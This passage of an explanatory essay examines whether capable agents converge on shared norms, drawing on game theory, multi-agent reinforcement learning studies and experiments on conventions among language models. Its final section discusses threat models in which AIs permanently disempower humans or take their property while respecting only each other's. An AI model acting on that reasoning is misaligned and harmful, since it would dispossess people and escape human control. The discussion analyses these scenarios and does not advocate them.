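|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **A shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

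In the only equilibrium, both players show heads at random half the time. If A can show heads with either hand, A has infinitely many equilibrium strategies, which differ in how often A uses each hand, but B's even mix of heads and tails is safe against all of them.

The same holds for any two-player zero-sum game. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be A's expected payoff when A plays *x* and B plays *y*, and suppose that (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′) are both equilibria. B can't gain by switching from *y* to *y*′ against *x*, and A can't gain by switching from *x*′ to *x* against *y*′. Therefore

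*u*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *u*(*x*, *y*′) ≤ *u*(*x*′, *y*′)

Exchanging the two equilibria gives the same chain of inequalities in the other direction, so all these payoffs are equal. Therefore *x* and *y*′ are also best replies to each other. Every equilibrium has the same value, and players can combine strategies from different equilibria without lowering their payoffs.

Choosing a side of the road is different, because both drivers want the same thing:

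| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **A keeps right** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

Two drivers are in equilibrium when both keep left or both keep right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash, although each is following a strategy that works perfectly where everyone else follows it. Choosing sides at random is also an equilibrium, because neither driver can gain by changing alone, but it is worse for both, with an average payoff of −4.5 each.

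A perfect chess player doesn't need to share any conventions with the opponent, so an engine doesn't need to learn any. It has no use for promises either, since no agreement about the game can make both sides better off. Human players do share some interests outside the game. For example, two tired grandmasters may agree to a quick draw to save energy for the next round. AlphaZero trained only on the results of single games, so this choice never arose in its training.

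Whether engines and people choose the same openings does not show whether they share norms. Games in which players' interests fully or partly align, such as Hanabi and Diplomacy, are more relevant. In these games, self-taught programs often failed to cooperate with unfamiliar players.

### What a norm does and what form it takes

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis argued that members of a group follow a convention, expect each other to follow it, and prefer to follow it as long as the others do. One of his examples is a telephone call that gets cut off. To reconnect, one person has to call back while the other waits, because the line is busy if both call. In the town Lewis describes, the original caller calls back, but the opposite rule would work just as well.

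The function of this convention is to reconnect a dropped call, and its form is the rule about who dials. Any group with unreliable telephones would find such a rule useful, but nothing about the problem favours one rule over another. Capable agents could therefore all be expected to develop a rule, but not necessarily the same one.

Promise-keeping is harder to explain, because someone who has already received the benefit of a deal can gain by breaking it. Repetition can remove the temptation. Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect for good. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, cooperating pays at least as well as defecting when

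3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least ½.

The folk theorem shows that repetition can support many other arrangements. If the players are patient enough, or likely enough to meet again, there is an equilibrium for every set of average payoffs that they could reach together and that gives each of them more than they could guarantee alone.

Unfair arrangements can also be stable. Suppose A always cooperates while B defects every second round, so A averages 1.5 points and B averages 4. If any departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection, A would get only 1 point a round after rebelling. The arrangement is stable if δ is above about 0.84. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, so a group might never develop a cooperative norm.

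The folk theorem therefore supports only part of the case for shared norms. Selfish players can cooperate only if they respond to breaches in some way, so a group that cooperates will probably have something like reciprocity. But what counts as a breach can vary widely, and the theorem gives no reason to expect fair rules.

### Learning agents and silly rules

A group can also enforce a rule that has no use. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how such a "silly rule" affected agents that learned by trial and error (*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, 2022).

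Eight agents at a time, from a population of twelve, gathered berries in a simulated world. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. Starting a hundred time steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, it got only 1 point for each berry. Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

The researchers compared three sets of rules:

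- **No rules.** No berry was taboo, and punishing never paid.
- **Important rule.** The poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it changed colour in the eyes of the others, and anyone who punished it made a profit of 15 points.
- **Silly rule.** The poisonous berry and one harmless berry were both taboo, with the same penalties.

Without taboos, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because its effect came too long after the meal. They did learn under either set of taboos, and the groups with the extra, useless taboo learned faster. The researchers trained 15 populations under each set and divided training into ten periods. The groups with the extra taboo earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, although the sixth-period difference was not significant after correcting for testing ten periods. The advantage later disappeared.

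Köster's team attributes this to the order in which agents learn. Agents have to learn to catch and punish offenders before avoiding the taboo berries becomes worthwhile. A second taboo gives them more offenders to practise on, and catching offenders takes the same skill whatever the rule. Among groups with only the important rule, those that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later (*r* = −0.79). The correlation was weaker in the silly-rule groups (*r* = −0.39) and could have been due to chance.

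The agents learned to avoid the harmless taboo berry as well as the poisonous one. Until they learned the poison's effect, they could not distinguish the two rules, because breaking either brought the same punishment. An observer who saw only a stable, well-enforced taboo could not tell whether it protected anyone.

This experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would invent norms, because the researchers chose the taboos and built in the profit for punishing offenders. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, calls this a clear limitation. The agents did learn for themselves how to enforce and obey the rules they were given.

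### Shared functions, and sometimes shared forms

One could defend convergent norms by claiming only that their broad functions will recur, even if their forms vary. Human societies fit this description. All of them have social norms, but their rules for punishing violations vary substantially, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*. Property norms also vary. Guive notes that hunter-gatherers often oblige a successful hunter to give the meat to the group, and that no hunter-gatherer group tolerates as much inequality as large modern societies do.

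But human societies share a biology and have borrowed from one another, so they are not independent tests. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared people directly with artificial agents. In their game, Clean Up, five players earn points by collecting apples. Pollution builds up in a nearby river and stops the apples growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean the river. Each player would rather let the others do the cleaning.

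The study tested 120 people and 120 agents. Both groups cleaned more and earned more when players could recognise each other and see how much each had contributed. Both organised the work by taking turns at the river. They could also have divided the river into territories, but neither group relied on this.

Here people and agents converged on the form as well as the function. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn than territories. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, the others can see that the apples will soon run out unless someone else takes over. Players would discover territories only if all five happened to keep to separate parts of the river, which is very unlikely early in training. People don't begin with random moves, but experience with other video games may encourage them to explore the whole map. The study didn't test this explanation. If it is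 right, different learners can arrive at the same convention when their shared surroundings make one option easier to find.

The agents had help in learning to cooperate. The researchers had given them a concern for reputation by penalizing them for cleaning less than the group average. A penalty for cleaning more than average was about one-fifteenth as strong. The researchers had also told the agents, in effect, that cleaning was what counted as contributing. Many earlier studies found that purely selfish agents starting from scratch do not learn to cooperate in such dilemmas. In one that Hughes's team describes, unselfish motives did not evolve when each agent's success depended only on its own rewards, but could evolve when group members shared their success.

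These results count against the idea that intelligence alone leads to cooperation. They fit better with the claim that agents that already care about their reputation will find similar ways to share work. Defenders also appeal to functions that can be too broad to predict much. For example, the definition of stealing in *Schelling Goodness* fits communal and private property equally well. Agents could respect everyone's expectations about who controls what and still disagree about who should own the land.

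### Conventions among language models

Language models can develop conventions with no central authority. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

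The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, all now old. Every population settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds of play across the whole group for every model except the oldest. Larger groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. This bias appeared even when single agents showed no preference at the start. In a version with only the letters Q and M, the groups leaned towards M. The bias came from how agents reacted to their history. After failing to match twice, one Llama model chose M next 85% of the time if it had played M and then Q, but chose Q only 45% of the time if it had played Q and then M. Small differences like this add up as agents meet others already influenced by them.

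The team then added agents that always played the losing letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

These are conventions in Lewis's sense, and their function is clearly distinct from their form. All four models developed a shared letter, but which letter depended on the model and on chance. But the game is a weak test of norms such as promise-keeping, because no agent could gain by breaking the convention.

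### Inherited or rediscovered?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human norms, so they may inherit those norms instead of rediscovering them. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise this objection to the naming game in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked each model ten times what the game resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy. Many also predicted that play would settle on one choice. The agents might therefore be repeating what their training text contained about such games.

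In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models believed they were playing a single partner. If each pair had stuck with its first success, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. Knowing the theory also doesn't explain why one letter wins, or why a committed minority can replace it. Groups of one Llama model abandoned an established letter without outside pressure.

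Both sides have a point, because they are explaining different things. The models may well have inherited the idea that matching a partner is good, and the prompt rewarded matching anyway, but they can't have learned from their training data that M would beat Q.

Agents trained without human text help to show which norms AI systems have to get from humans. Hanabi programs develop elaborate codes without human examples, so conventions can arise independently when players share a goal. When interests conflict, selfish agents usually fail to cooperate unless researchers add a motive such as concern for reputation. So if a language model keeps a promise it would gain by breaking, the behavior more likely comes from human influence, through its text or training, than from independent discovery.

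Inheriting human norms can still make a model behave well, but it gives no reason to expect the same norms in a system trained differently. The inherited norms may also fade with further training. In Diplomacy, a program that had learned from human games got worse at playing with human-like partners as it trained further by self-play.

Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a completely new game, or controlling what they read in training. They also note that humans have the same problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

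### When one side is far stronger

Axelrod's programs and Köster's agents were roughly equal, in that any of them could hurt any other. The folk theorem depends on this. Suppose the stronger of two players can seize what the weaker one has, gaining 5 now and 4 in every later round because the weaker player can no longer withhold anything. Cooperation gives only 3 a round, so the stronger player does better by seizing, however likely the two are to meet again.

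Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under current law, humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other. After a permanent victory, there are no later rounds in which the loser could punish the winner. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides have more to gain from continuing to deal with each other. Guive supports a similar plan but points out that theirs assumes AIs will want to buy human labour.

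Guive's own argument doesn't need humans to be useful or able to retaliate, because the threat comes from other AIs. Guive compares the situation to Alaska's. The other 49 states could take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of property by force, but doing so would destroy trust in property everywhere. Guive accepts that the argument fails if one AI dominates the world, if AIs can coordinate almost perfectly, or if they can agree to protect only each other's property.

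*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, considers that last possibility likely. A person who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer will rob the neighbours. Similarly, AIs could take human property without making other AIs distrust them, especially if they could inspect each other's minds to check for honesty. On this view, AIs might all respect each other's property but not humans'.

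Much depends on whether the AIs see humans as members of the same system or as outsiders. Guive describes the British colonisation of Tasmania as the most plausible case of total expropriation that was clearly rational for the stronger side. The Tasmanians had far weaker technology and no authorities the British could negotiate with. By contrast, when the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokee, other tribes with their own dealings to protect became less willing to trust its offers, which made later conflicts worse for the United States. But both cases involve only humans, and the gap between humans and a much more capable AI could be far wider.

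Köster's berry game could test the effect of unequal power on a small scale. Researchers could make one agent immune to the punishing beam and leave the rules the same for the others. That agent would have no reason to respect the taboo on the harmless berry, however well the others enforced it. It would probably keep eating the poisonous berry too, since the agents without taboos never learned to avoid it.
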